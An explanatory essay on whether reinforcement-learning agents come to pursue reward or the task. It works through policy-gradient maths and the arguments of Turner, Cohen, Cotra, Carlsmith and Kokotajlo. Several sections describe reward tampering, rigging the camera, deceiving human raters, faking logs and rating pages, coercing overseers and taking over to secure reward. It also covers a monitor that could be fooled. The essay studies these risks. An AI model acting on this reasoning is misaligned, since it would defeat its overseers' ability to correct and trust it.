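# Does a trained agent's idea of reward settle on the signal closest to its training updates?

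## How reward becomes a change in a model's weights

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by scoring its attempts at a task. Some process gives each attempt a number, called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the system so that behaviour which scored well becomes more likely. Developers use this method to teach robots to handle objects and programs to play games. They also use it to make language models, which first learn by predicting text, better at following instructions and writing software.

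The algorithm adjusts a set of weights, the numbers, often billions of them, that determine what a neural network does with its input. The trained network, called the policy, takes in a situation, such as a camera image or a request for code, and gives a probability to each possible action. Several steps lie between a finished attempt and a change in the weights, and AI safety researchers disagree about what an agent will pursue after many such changes. It might pursue the task itself, such as cleaning a room or writing a correct program, or it might pursue some part of the scoring process, such as the grader's approval or the recorded score. Agents with these two goals behave alike as long as good work is the only way to get a good score, but they behave differently once there is another way to get one.

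### One attempt at a coding task

Suppose a developer is training a language model to write Python, and one task is to write a function that returns the median of a list. The model writes its program one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each token counts as an action, and the actions that share a reward make up an episode.

A grader, which can be a test suite, a human rater or another model, then judges the program. For code, the training software usually runs the program and converts the outcome into a reward, as *Ockhamareto* (2026) describes in a study of automatic test-writing. With tests, nobody has to train a judge, but the tests cover only the cases that somebody thought to write down, and they do not measure whether the code is readable.

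Some developers therefore use a reward model, a second network that learns to predict judgments made by people or based on a written standard. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the most common type learns from pairs of texts in which one was preferred to the other, and predicts the probability that a new text belongs with the preferred ones. In *CodeScaler* (2026), a reward model scores each program, and the training software transforms the score before using it as the reward.

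The median task can have both kinds of grader. A December 2025 essay, *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, uses as its running example a coding agent whose reward adds the tests passed to a reward model's score. If the test result is the fraction of tests passed and the reward model's score runs from 0 to 1, four attempts at the task might score as follows.

| Attempt | Tests passed | Reward-model score | Reward | Advantage |
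| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 10 of 10 | 0.6 | 1.6 | +1.41 |
| B | 7 of 10 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0 |
| C | 5 of 10 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0 |
| D | 1 of 10 | 0.3 | 0.4 | −1.41 |

The training software holds the summed reward in memory and usually writes it to a log. These copies can differ, and only the one that the update reads affects the weights. *Fitness-Seekers*, an essay from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, describes a case where a bug lets a model overwrite the reward used in the update while the tests still fail and the log still holds a low number.

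From the reward the software computes a return for each action, which is the sum of the rewards that follow it, with later ones counting for less:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. Language models usually get a single reward at the end of the episode, so with γ set to 1, every token of attempt A has the same return, 1.6. If a robot gets a reward for each item it picks up, returns differ between actions, because a later action gets no credit for items already in the bin.

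The last column of the table shows the advantage, which is how much better an action's return was than some baseline. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm for training language models, uses the average reward across a group of attempts at the same task as its baseline. It subtracts this average from each attempt's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. In the table, the average is 1.0 and the standard deviation is about 0.42, so attempt A's reward is 1.41 standard deviations above the group's average.

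Attempts B and C both earned a reward of 1.0, but neither leads the software to change the policy, so reward and reinforcement need to be kept distinct. Reinforcement is the change in weights that makes a behaviour more likely, and reward only helps to set its size and direction. Training rules can separate the two further. In *Selective Left-Shift* (2026), which also rewards code for passing tests and for building properly, the software sets every advantage in a group to zero if no attempt reached the maximum reward. That maximum is 2.0 for the median task, so under this rule even attempt A, which passed all ten tests, would not change the weights.

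### The update

The simplest form of the update, the policy gradient, is one line:

Δθ = α · A · ∇θ log πθ(a | s)

The symbol θ stands for all the policy's weights, and Δθ for the change in them from one action. The situation s is the policy's input at that moment, which for the coding model is the request plus the tokens it has written so far. The action a is the token it wrote next, and πθ(a | s) is the probability that the policy, with its present weights, gave to that token. The gradient, ∇θ, is a list with one entry for each weight, giving the rate at which the logarithm of that probability changes as its weight increases. Together, the entries show how to adjust the weights to make the action more likely. A is the advantage, and α, the learning rate, is a small positive number that keeps each step small.

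Consider a toy policy with a single weight, the log-odds that a program sorts the list before it picks out the middle element. If the policy currently sorts 20% of the time, the gradient of the log-probability of sorting is one minus that probability, or 0.8. If attempt A sorted its list and α is 0.1, its advantage of 1.41 raises the weight by 0.1 × 1.41 × 0.8, about 0.11, and the chance of sorting goes from 20% to nearly 22%. If the same program had received attempt D's advantage instead, the weight would have fallen by 0.11 and the chance of sorting would have dropped to about 18%. The gradient is 0.8 in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the advantage.

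Reward enters the update as a multiplier, after the action is over. The policy computes its probabilities from s, and the formula doesn't require s to contain the reward, the advantage or any hint that either exists. A developer may show the model its scores, and the training text may describe reinforcement learning, but the update works just as well without either.

Working systems use more elaborate versions of the formula, but the reward plays the same role. The version of GRPO in *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs* (2026) replaces the log-probability with the ratio of an output's probability under the new weights to its probability under the old ones. It clips that ratio to a narrow band around 1 and adds a penalty for drifting away from a reference model. The policy conditions only on the prompt, and the reward appears only inside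 the advantage. Clipping also weakens the link between reward and reinforcement, because a higher return brings no extra reinforcement once an action's probability has changed by a set amount in a step. Redwood Research puts the usual limit at around 20%.

Standard GRPO also applies the same multiplier, the advantage, to every token in an attempt, so attempt A's +1.41 strengthens the line that sorts the list, the choice of variable names and a pointless comment alike. Working out which actions and computations should be strengthened or weakened is called credit assignment. *Execution-Grounded Credit Assignment for GRPO in Code Generation* (Kumar, Kumar and Gupta, 2026) tests a more precise method. It runs a failing program beside a correct reference solution, finds the first point at which the two behave differently, and applies the advantage only to the tokens responsible. The resulting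 model solved 82.1% of HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, on its first try, 3.1 percentage points more than with plain GRPO. This modest gain came from changing which tokens were updated, while the grader's verdicts stayed the same.

### What predicts reinforcement, what the agent can represent, and what it pursues

We can ask three separate questions about each quantity in the chain (tests passed, reward-model score, stored reward, return, advantage), and people arguing about reward often switch from one question to another.

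Which variable best predicts reinforcement depends on the training set-up, so an engineer could identify it from the code and logs without examining the model. In the example above, the advantage predicts the update almost perfectly, the stored reward predicts it well, and the number of tests passed predicts it less well, because attempts B and C passed different numbers of tests but had the same effect.

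Which variables an agent can represent depends on what its network has learned and what input it receives. The online essay *Reward Button Alignment* describes two set-ups that differ in what a hypothetical AI, built somewhat like a brain, can observe. In one, a person visibly presses a button just before each reward arrives, which gives the AI a conspicuous event to attach value to. In the other, the developers pause the AI after it sends an email, score the email, and restart the AI with the reward already delivered, so it never sees the scoring.

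A system that never observes its scoring may still know about it. Situational awareness is a model's knowledge of what it is and how people train it, and its ability to use that knowledge when choosing actions. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) treats it as a matter of degree. A model with a lot of it could use facts such as which behaviour its supervisors are looking for, which algorithms and data they probably use, and how they might deploy other copies of it. A later revision of the paper reports that a March 2023 version of GPT-4 correctly answered 85% of a set of questions about its own nature and training. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes situational awareness as still rising while every leading laboratory expands its reinforcement learning. Meinke,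 a co-author of that study, suggests that a model might think of reward as what the grader wants, as whatever will update its weights, or as the number in a particular memory location.

Alex Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* supplies a usable test of what an agent pursues. The tester offers the agent a choice between reward without the completed task and the completed task without reward, and sees which it reliably takes. An agent is a reward-seeker if it chooses actions because it expects them to bring reward. Knowing how it is scored does not make it one, just as a student can know how examiners mark and still care about the subject.

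Reward hacking does not settle the question either. It means scoring well in a way the designers did not intend, while leaving the scoring process intact. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model can learn to insert a marker that skips difficult tests as a narrow habit, without reasoning about reward. In reward tampering, the agent changes the process that computes, records or delivers the reward. *Clarifying wireheading terminology* makes a similar distinction between exploiting a reward function and feeding it false inputs.

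### The correlation argument and the main reply

The case for expecting reward-seekers starts from the first of those questions and ends with an answer to the third. Pieces of it appear in several works, and together they make an argument of four premises and a conclusion:

1. Training strengthens whatever motivation earns reinforcement.
2. Task features, such as correct code, sometimes come apart from reinforcement.
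3. Signals nearer the update, such as the reward model's score or the stored reward, come apart from it less often.
4. A capable agent can represent those signals.
5. So the agent's goal moves to them.

The first premise is close to the simplest hypothesis in *Physics of RL*, an essay on how reward-seeking might emerge. That hypothesis is that a pattern of thought that correlates with high reward grows over the course of training. Suppose one of the ten tests for the median function is wrong and expects the lower of the two middle values when the list has an even length. Correct code fails that test, so a tendency to write whatever the grader will accept gets a larger advantage than a tendency to write correct code, provided the model can guess what the test expects. Human graders make similar errors. Ngo and colleagues give the example of supervisors who assign rewards based on false beliefs,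 which favours being convincing over being right.

The second tendency can also fail, because a bug or an overwritten file can keep a grader's verdict from reaching the update intact. The third premise is therefore a matter of degree, and the argument, taken to its limit, points past the grader to the stored reward or even the return. Ngo and colleagues adopt a milder form of the conclusion as a rule of thumb: other things being equal, a policy is more likely to learn goals that correlate more consistently with reward. Their candidates include goals about the feedback mechanism itself, such as maximising the number that a human supervisor records. Redwood Research considers reward one of several plausible targets, along with the return on a single action and continued influence over the model's behaviour, and calls it far from certain that training will produce any of them.

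The main reply comes from Turner. *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that, in policy-gradient training of the kind described above, an update strengthens the computations that led to the rewarded action. Early in training, those computations concern visible features of the task. By the time the agent can represent the mechanism that produces reward, it already has goals built around those features, and it will judge any plan to take control of the mechanism by whether the plan serves those goals.

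## A planning agent that sees its reward as a number on a box

Turner's reply concerns networks that training shapes from outside, whether or not they observe a reward. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) instead considers an agent that observes its reward, learns a model of how its actions affect later rewards, and picks the actions that the model predicts will bring the most reward. The paper argues that if such an agent is capable enough, and a few other conditions hold, it will take control of the process that delivers its reward.

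### The box, the camera and two hypotheses

The thought experiment assumes that one hard problem, measuring how well the world is going, is already solved. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1, which correctly gives the state of the world as a fraction of the best it could be. The developers point a camera at the box, and a program reads the digits in the image and passes the number to the agent as its reward. Nobody can write the rules of the real world into the agent's code, as a programmer can with the rules of chess, so the agent has to learn from experience what its reward depends on.

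Two hypotheses fit that experience equally well:

- The far hypothesis: the reward equals the number on the box.
- The near hypothesis: the reward equals the number that the camera sees.

Michael Cohen, the paper's first author, calls these the distal and proximal models in the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. Other such models are possible, such as one in which the reward equals the number sent down a wire after the program has read the image. An agent sure of the distal model can raise its reward only by improving the world, whereas one sure of the proximal model can hold up a card with a 1 on it.

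Bayes' rule, the formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, shows why more of the same experience doesn't help. In terms of odds, it reads:

P(near | D) / P(far | D) = [P(D | near) / P(D | far)] × [P(near) / P(far)]

D is the agent's record of past actions, observations and rewards. The last bracket holds the odds before the agent saw any of this, and the bracket before it, the likelihood ratio, compares how well the two hypotheses predicted the record. As long as nothing has come between the box and the camera, both hypotheses predicted the same rewards, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. If the agent started out thinking the far hypothesis nine times as likely as the near one, it will still think so after a million readings, even if it has learned a great deal about what changes the number.

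A single experiment can separate the two hypotheses. Suppose the box shows 0.4 and the agent puts a card reading 1.0 in front of the camera. The far hypothesis predicts a reward of 0.4, and the near hypothesis predicts 1.0. The equipment will send 1.0, because it passes on whatever the camera sees. If the agent gave that result a probability of 99% under the near hypothesis and 1% under the far one (allowing for a glitch), the likelihood ratio is 99, and the odds for the near hypothesis rise from 1:9 to 11:1. A second trial with the same result raises them to 1,089:1.

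As long as the equipment works, the experiment can have only one result, because once we know what the camera saw, the number on the box doesn't help us predict the agent's reward. Cohen and colleagues argue more generally that an agent may suppose its developers were satisfied by the sending of the reward itself, and "no observation can refute that".

One of the podcast's hosts asked whether the developers could hold up cards during training and use some signal, such as a button, to tell the agent that those rewards don't count. Cohen answered that a slightly longer version of the near hypothesis would then fit the data, namely that the reward is what the camera sees whenever nobody is pressing the button. The added condition makes the hypothesis more complex, so the agent may initially consider it less probable. Cohen thought it worth studying whether developers could add enough complexity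 this way that the agent would never consider the near hypothesis.

### When the experiment is worth its cost

An agent that thinks the near hypothesis is unlikely may still have good reason to test it. Suppose it gives the hypothesis a probability of 1% and currently earns 0.6 per step. If the hypothesis is true, keeping a card in front of the camera would earn 1.0 per step. The agent gives up one unit of reward to run the test. Ignoring any response from the developers, the expected gain is 0.01 × 0.4 × T, where T is the number of future steps the agent considers. This exceeds the reward given up once T passes 250. For an agent that counts only its next five rewards, the expected gain is 0.02, so the test isn't worth running. If the probability is one in a billion instead of 1%, the agent would have to look 2.5 billion steps ahead for the expected gain to match the reward given up.

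Cohen used this kind of reasoning on the Effective Altruism Forum to answer the objection that "do what the supervisor is hoping for" may be a more natural reading of past rewards than "maximise the signal". Cohen replied that even if the agent finds the intended reading quite a bit more plausible, the other would be worth trying, just in case, because it is easy to test and the agent has a long horizon.

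### The six assumptions

In the Hear This Idea interview, Cohen goes through the paper's assumptions one at a time. In short form, they are:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from at least as well as a person would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, so it will pay for useful information.
3. It doesn't begin with an overwhelming bias towards the far hypothesis.
4. Experiments that separate the hypotheses are cheap.
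5. Some course of action open to the agent would give it lasting control over its reward.
6. A much more capable agent will beat less capable ones in a contest, if winning is possible.

The first four assumptions are enough to lead the agent to the near hypothesis, and the last two make the result catastrophic. Cohen argues that holding a card in front of the camera for a few seconds would be a poor plan, because people would notice and switch the agent off. The plan with the highest expected reward is to make sure that nobody can ever interfere with what the camera sees, and there is always some remaining risk to reduce, such as a comet. The University of Oxford's public summary of the paper, *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, describes the result as a competition for energy that leaves people none for growing food. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) repeats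 the conclusion, but only if the agent's available actions make such an outcome possible.

The first part of the argument depends mainly on Assumption 3, and whether that assumption holds depends on the task. Cohen expects it to fail for a chess program. "I get reward when I win" is far simpler than a hypothesis involving the planet Earth, a computer on it and a program that evaluates the board, and it is hard to see how anyone could test the longer hypothesis by making chess moves. An agent that works with cameras and computers already has to model them, so representing the near hypothesis adds little complexity.

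The other assumptions can fail too. Cohen has designed an agent that violates assumption 2, though he expects ordinary progress in reinforcement learning to produce agents that satisfy it. Assumption 4 fails if the agent's horizon is short enough, because an experiment then uses up a larger share of the rewards the agent cares about. Cohen suggests breaking assumption 5 by sealing the agent in an enclosure with the person who rewards it, and having it care only about rewards that arrive before that person leaves. The agent might still manipulate the person, but it would have no reason to influence what they do after leaving.

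The hosts also asked why an agent that prefers the camera to the box would stop at the camera. A memory cell in its own computer also holds the reward, and rewriting that cell sounds easier than taking over the world. Cohen replied that the agent would have to do both, since people could still shut down a machine with a rewritten cell. Once the agent had secured the camera and was almost certain of full reward permanently, tampering with its own computer would be an untried step that might go wrong. So even in this idealised case, the argument doesn't establish that the agent ends up pursuing the stored reward, which is even closer to the training updates, because it may settle for any signal it can control securely.

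### Why the near hypothesis is true of this agent

This agent's designers built its planning algorithm to predict and maximise the number that arrives as reward. The near and far hypotheses are guesses about what determines that number. The agent settles on the near hypothesis because it is correct, as an engineer could confirm by following the wires. When the agent holds up the card, it corrects a mistaken belief, but its goal is still to receive a high number as reward.

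A policy trained with the policy gradient need not contain any such quantity. If training has given a network the goal of improving the world, learning that a card can fool the camera gives it no reason to hold one up, unless it already wants reward or expects the resulting update to serve its goal. Training might still push it to do so, because if it happened to hold up a card and received 1.0, the update would make it more likely to hold one up again. But that change in behaviour would come from reinforcement and not from the Bayesian argument.

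Descriptions of reinforcement learning often blur this difference. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) says that we can see training as a search for a policy that maximises expected reward. The algorithm compares policies by their expected reward, but a policy can do well in that comparison without calculating expected reward itself. A note added to *Reward is not the optimization target* in September 2023 limits the essay's claims to model-free policy-gradient training, in which the algorithm learns no model of how the world responds to actions. The essay and the box argument can therefore both be right about the agents they describe, although researchers dispute which other training algorithms would produce reward-seekers.

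### The delusion box and two kinds of tampering

Earlier formal work also started from agents with a fixed quantity to maximise. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau imagined a delusion box, a device between the environment and the agent's senses that the agent can program to alter its observations in any way. Those observations include the reward, so a reinforcement-learning agent can set the box to show the maximum reward of 1 at every step.

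They also worked out how sure of the device an agent needs to be before it makes the switch. Let P be the probability the agent gives to the device's existence, and r̄ the average reward it expects if it leaves the device alone. Using the device is worth at least P. Leaving it alone is worth at most P · r̄ + (1 − P), even if we generously suppose that honest work would earn full reward in a world without the device. The agent will therefore use the device no later than the point at which

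P > 1 / (2 − r̄)

If honest work brings 0.6, the threshold is about 71%. The proof assumes the agent has already explored enough to reach the probability it needs.

Ring and Orseau compared this agent with three others. An agent whose task is to make its observations match a goal will use the device to produce matching observations, and one whose task is to predict its inputs will use the device to make them predictable. Only an agent whose task is to gain knowledge mostly leaves the device alone, because it learns nothing about the outside world from observations it wrote itself. In a second set-up, the environment can also rewrite the agent's code. Under some simplifying conditions, the best reinforcement-learning agent then behaves exactly like an agent whose only task is to preserve its code, since it can keep its reward at the maximum for as long as it survives.

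One proposed remedy is to define the agent's goal over its model of the world rather than its observations. Such an agent would recognize that putting a card in front of the camera changes only what it observes. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* defends this idea, which Bill Hibbard set out in 2012. It concedes that the agent's model must be accurate, but points out that an agent with a bad model will fail in much simpler ways, such as mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer.

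The delusion box covers interference with what the agent observes, but an agent might instead change the rule that turns observations into reward. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, separate the two. In input tampering, the agent corrupts the information that the reward function receives, for example by holding a card in front of the camera. In reward function tampering, it changes the function itself, for example by rewriting the program that reads the digits so it always returns 1.

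Everitt and colleagues analyse both with causal influence diagrams, which are graphs whose nodes stand for the agent's decisions, the states of the world and the rewards, with arrows showing what can affect what. An agent can have an instrumental goal of changing something, meaning changing it to get more reward, only if a path of arrows leads from one of its decisions through that thing to a reward. Such a path makes tampering possible but not certain, because an arrow means only that one thing may affect another.

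Their running example is a small grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds. The reward at each step is

R = θ_diamond × (diamonds in the goal area) + θ_rock × (rocks in the goal area)

Each θ is either −1 or +1, and the agent can flip it by standing on a particular square. At the start the values wrongly favour rocks, but visiting the user's square corrects them. A standard optimal agent sets both to +1 and collects everything. The grid has one diamond and two rocks, so the agent gets a reward of 3 per step, while the intended function would give at most 1.

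A different planning rule removes this incentive. The agent scores each possible future with its current reward function, even if that function would have changed by then, so flipping a value no longer makes any plan look better. An agent that foresees that a corrected reward function would change its later actions avoids the user and keeps gathering rocks, while one whose planning ignores that effect has no reason to avoid the user and gathers diamonds as intended. Preventing input tampering takes a separate design principle.

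These results show which plans would bring more reward under a given design. Everitt and colleagues count any agent that optimises a reward signal as a reinforcement-learning agent, and they say they deal only with the objective the training process sets. They leave aside the separate problem of whether a trained network comes to have that objective.

### Objections to the paper, and Cohen's answers

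That problem is behind the Hear This Idea hosts' main objection. Training may be more like breeding from the best dog in a litter than like giving a dog treats. The dogs don't need to know about the selection, let alone want to do well in it.

Cohen's first answer is that the word "reward" is confusing and unnecessary. To do well, an agent that plays one unfamiliar video game after another has to work out during each game what counts as success, so it must treat something it observes, probably the score, as evidence about its goal. That observation reaches the agent through a physical channel, which the agent could interfere with. A chatbot might care only about hearing "perfect, that's great" from its user, and it could then try to control what the microphone picks up. Agents that infer a goal from watching people face the same ambiguity. An agent of this kind could conclude that the purpose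 of the behaviour it saw was to get human-like actions recorded on its machine.

This answer extends the argument to agents that never see a reward, provided they have to learn their goals as they go. It also changes the conclusion, because the chatbot seeks a user's praise rather than the number used in the training update. Cohen accepts that some of the disagreement is about wording. He would say that a chess program believes reward comes from winning, while others would say that it just wants to win, and he considers the two descriptions equivalent. He prefers his own because it draws attention to the strong bias the program needs to ignore every other hypothesis.

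In his second answer, he asks whether an agent could get far more reward than any person without trying to get reward. This is a good point if the agent has to get that much reward even when the box and the camera disagree. But if they always agree in training, a network that is excellent at improving the world will score as highly as one that is excellent at controlling the camera, so training won't favor either.

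The hosts also raised evolution, which selected humans for leaving descendants without making most of us care about that for its own sake. Cohen replied that evolution is a slow, crude optimiser that works only with situations that have occurred. Sperm banks are too recent for it to have adapted us to them. A training algorithm with a good model of the world could generate imaginary cases in which an old proxy for reward stops working, and train the policy on those. This helps only if the cases include some where the signal doesn't match success at the task, and the algorithm scores them by the signal.

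Cohen gives a similar answer about agents that learn the wrong goal because two goals always coincided in training. He says a rational agent would try the more likely goal in a new situation, see whether reward followed, and adjust. He grants that an agent can't do this if it no longer receives reward after training, though he expects such an agent to be less useful for some purposes.

He also doubted that the argument applies to moderately capable agents. An agent that cannot take over will expect people to shut it down if it does anything that looks bad, so interfering with its reward would usually be a poor way to get more reward.

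## A model that could locate its reward in a database, a rater's entry or a rater's opinion

Cohen's agents pursue reward because their designers gave them a planning algorithm that maximises it. In *Without specific countermeasures* (2022), Ajeya Cotra considers a network that learns its goals in training, and argues that a company which took only basic precautions would probably lose control to it. Her argument depends partly on what it would mean for the network to maximise its reward. She offers three readings of this and doesn't choose among them.

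### How Alex learns where its reward comes from

In Cotra's scenario, a company called Magma trains a single network, Alex, to do scientific research at a computer. Alex receives images of a screen and responds with keystrokes. Magma first trains it to predict text and video, then to imitate people working at computers. Finally, Magma trains it with reinforcement learning on puzzles, games, programming and business advice, with rewards that come from human raters, game scores and other models.

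Cotra assumes that this kind of training can produce a system capable of frontier research, and that Magma keeps making Alex more powerful without pausing. Magma trains away any bad behaviour it notices, but takes no special precautions against a takeover. She thinks events are very unlikely to follow this exact course, but expects her conclusions to hold in more realistic versions with the same assumptions.

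Alex would learn a lot about its own training. Magma wants it to automate machine-learning research, which includes writing reward functions and building the web pages where raters enter their scores. The raters would probably also teach Alex that it is a model in training, because knowing this would make it a better assistant. Cotra compares Alex to an English student who knows how a professor's politics affect the marks.

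Raters make predictable mistakes, so Alex could sometimes get more reward by deceiving them. Cotra points out that if the Catholic Church had trained Alex in the 1400s, Alex would probably have got more reward by hiding a discovery that the Earth goes round the Sun. She describes a model as "playing the training game" when it makes its behaviour look as good as possible to its developers and knowingly ignores their intent whenever their intent conflicts with reward. By being honest, Alex could at best get as much reward as it would from this strategy, and only if it never met a case in training where it could tell that lying would get more.

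### Three readings of "maximize reward"

Once Alex passes its safety tests, Magma connects huge numbers of copies to the internet and keeps training them on the results of their work. Their research soon moves too fast for people to follow, so the rewards depend more and more on crude signs such as rising profits. Cotra describes what Alex might do at this stage under each reading:

- The record: Alex wants a high number in the data centre's record of the episode. It could seize the data centre, edit the number and fight off anyone who tried to change it back.
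- The entry: Alex wants certain people to enter a positive number. It could take them hostage and force them to enter high scores.
- The opinion: Alex wants certain people to believe, in the long run, that it is doing a good job. It could show them invented logs and bug reports, or change their beliefs directly with drugs or brain surgery. The faking is easier to imagine, Cotra notes, if Alex itself wrote almost all of the data centre's software.

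These goals could lead to different behaviour even in the lab, where Alex couldn't overpower anyone. The *Appendices* to Cotra's essay list ways Alex might exploit weaknesses in Magma's systems, and some would satisfy one goal but not another. Suppose Alex has designed a chip with an obvious flaw, and a rater is about to review it.

| What Alex does | High number on record? | Rater enters a good score? | Rater thinks Alex did well? |
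| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Edits the log of its work to hide the flaw | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sends the rater a fake instruction to click thumbs-up as an attention check | Yes | Yes | No |
| Changes the rating page so that clicking thumbs-down records a thumbs-up | Yes | No | No |

The pattern reverses if the software loses a good score. The rater has already praised the design and clicked thumbs-up, so only an agent that wants the score on record has a reason to restore it.

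Magma could stage such opportunities and give Alex a negative reward for taking them. Cotra expects this to make Alex more cautious, but thinks Alex would eventually find an opportunity that nobody could have staged, such as a software flaw that it recognised only through its own discoveries about hardware. As long as nobody exploits a fault, the raters enter their actual opinions and the database stores those entries correctly, so all three goals lead Alex to do the same work for the same reward.

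### Why Cotra's conclusion doesn't depend on the choice

People who control the rewards can't always give the maximum, because training improves a model only if better work earns more. Alex could give itself the maximum every time if it had secure control of the process. Suppose it expects 70% of the maximum under human control, 100% after a successful takeover and nothing after a failed one. Attempting a takeover would then have a higher expected reward than obedience if the chance of success were above 70%. The calculation is the same whether the reward is a database record, a rater's entry or a rater's opinion. Cotra accepts that some interpretations of reward may be harder to satisfy than others, but expects most of them to favour a takeover eventually.

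A model that didn't want reward could reach the same decision. Cotra imagines that training gave Alex a mixture of motives, such as a drive to understand things or to finish tasks quickly, and argues that it could pursue most of them more freely if people couldn't retrain it. She accepts that Alex might sincerely want to help people, but even then it would have had to deceive its raters to earn the most reward. So once it understood its training, reward would no longer favour that wish over other motives.

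Many goals lead to a takeover in this argument, so we can infer little about which goal a trained model will have from the prediction that it will take over.

### One category for the whole reward process

Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, groups Cotra's readings together. He treats every stage of the reward process, from the sensors that watch the AI to the update of its weights, as one target, because he expects success at one stage to be "very tightly correlated" with success at the others during training. An AI counts as a "training-gamer" if it understands this process and deliberately tries to do well by any part of it, like an engineer who works for a good performance review rather than for good widgets. Carlsmith recognises that agents that care about different stages might behave very differently in new situations, and he calls for experiments to test this.

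Cotra's database example has drawn more doubt than the rest of her argument. In an online discussion, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt called the "number in the datacenter" case "super unlikely", though he gave no reason. He found her more general account reasonable, and said it would still hold if we replaced "reward" with whatever resulted in reinforcement while training continued. That phrase covers all three readings, because the rater's opinion, the rater's entry and the database record all contribute to reinforcement when the system works properly.

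Greenblatt also thought that a basic precaution might defeat this threat. Developers could train a second copy of the model as a monitor, using examples of actions that people had labelled as bad. If models simply learn to pursue what did well in training, the monitor has no particular reason to fail, although the policy might find an input that fools it. The precaution works only for actions that people could have recognised as dangerous.

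More recent work on language models also mostly leaves the question open. OpenAI defines reward-seeking by how much a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what graders prefer, which doesn't require the model to care about a stored number. Meinke only tries to distinguish models that take high-reward actions from models that think about the grading process and optimise for it. In January 2026, Redwood Research complained that researchers had taken "insufficient care" in defining the category.

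### The loss variable

Ngo and colleagues' list of goals about the feedback mechanism includes minimising the loss variable, which is at the end of the chain. The software uses the gradient of this number to change the weights.

They suggest two ways a model could learn such a goal. A model that understands its training might begin by exploiting its raters' errors, and each success could strengthen a habit of thinking about how to influence its feedback. Or it might tamper directly with the reward mechanism, which can earn a high reward even if the raters make no mistakes.

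The loss variable is a strange thing for a reward-trained agent to want, however. In the simple policy gradient, the usual loss for one action is

L = −A · log πθ(a | s)

An action with a positive advantage has a loss of at least zero. If the policy gave an action a probability of 1% and its advantage turned out to be −1.41, its loss is about −6.5. A policy that wanted a low loss would therefore choose unlikely actions that it expected to score badly, and the update would make those choices less likely. Wanting a low loss makes more sense in text prediction, where a lower loss means better performance. But in this kind of reinforcement learning, the loss is the last number computed before the update, and it is a worse guide to reinforcement than the reward it is computed from. The correlation argument's third premise, that signals nearer the update diverge from reinforcement less often, fails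 at this step.

### Being reinforced, or doing what would have been reinforced

Cotra's readings all concern events in the world: a number changes, a person types or a person forms a belief. Kokotajlo (2025), in *AI Goals Forecast*, distinguishes an agent that tries to get reinforced from one that tries to do whatever training would reinforce if it were still going on. The forecast accompanies the scenario *AI 2027* and concerns Agent-3, an imagined system that does the work of human research engineers ten times faster.

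Kokotajlo says the difference matters when training has stopped, or when the agent can edit the code that scores it. Suppose Agent-3 gains access to its grading code. If it wants to be reinforced, it has a reason to make the code return the top score. If it wants to do what the old process would have reinforced, changing the code doesn't help, because it judges its work by how the original code would have scored it. It may still write a misleading report if the report would have fooled the old graders.

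An agent of the latter kind has a less obvious reason to seize a data centre. Carlsmith similarly distinguishes caring about a physical reward process from caring about a hypothetical one, though he still worries that the hypothetical kind could lead to power-seeking. He also thinks a model is more likely to aim at whatever process is currently scoring it than at a fixed one from the past. If developers change the grading in 2024, a model that keeps trying to satisfy the 2023 version will receive less reward, and training will push it towards the new version for as long as training continues. In Cotra's scenario, Alex continues to receive rewards at work, and Cotra thinks any plausible way of maximising them would be bad for people.

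Kokotajlo also compares how directly different targets enter training. Developers imperfectly turn their intentions into a written specification, or Spec, and AI graders then read the Spec and imperfectly turn it into reinforcement. He calls the Spec "closer to the action" than the developers' intentions, which affect training only now and then. He also says the Spec is more precise than the wishes of hundreds of employees, and that reinforcement is more precise still. These are reasons to expect an AI's goals to move from intentions to Spec to reinforcement.

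His main argument for the last step is that an agent with any other goal will sometimes score lower than one obsessed with reinforcement, and training will then change it. He lists several replies:

- The graders may be so accurate that following the Spec and getting reinforced never conflict in training.
- Conflicts may be too rare to matter in a finite amount of training.
- Most people aren't obsessed with whatever reinforces their own behaviour. Drug addicts may be the closest comparison.
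- Behaviour in unfamiliar situations may depend on which goals the network finds simplest, since reward doesn't constrain it there.

Developers might also notice the problem, by offering Agent-3 heavy reinforcement for something that plainly violates the Spec and seeing whether it accepts.

Kokotajlo and two fellow forecasters, Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland, estimated how likely each type of goal was to feature prominently in a true account of Agent-3's behaviour. Several types can feature prominently at once, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

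| Type of goal | Kokotajlo | Larsen | Lifland |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What the Spec says | 25% | 5% | 40% |
| What the developers intend | 15% | 30% | 40% |
| An unintended version of either | 70% | 40% | 50% |
| Reward or reinforcement | 50% | 5% | 20% |
| Proxies, or generally useful aims such as resources | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| Other | 50% | 90% | 50% |

The forecasters' probabilities for reinforcement differ by a factor of ten, and the page still gave the same figures in April 2026. Even Kokotajlo's 50% is for something broader than the number in the database, because the category includes getting reinforced, scoring highly on the metric "or something like that". The published scenario doesn't depict an AI that wants reinforcement either. Agent-3 ends up with a badly distorted version of the Spec, and its successor, Agent-4, ends up with proxies and generally useful aims.

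### Reasons to expect the recorded number in particular

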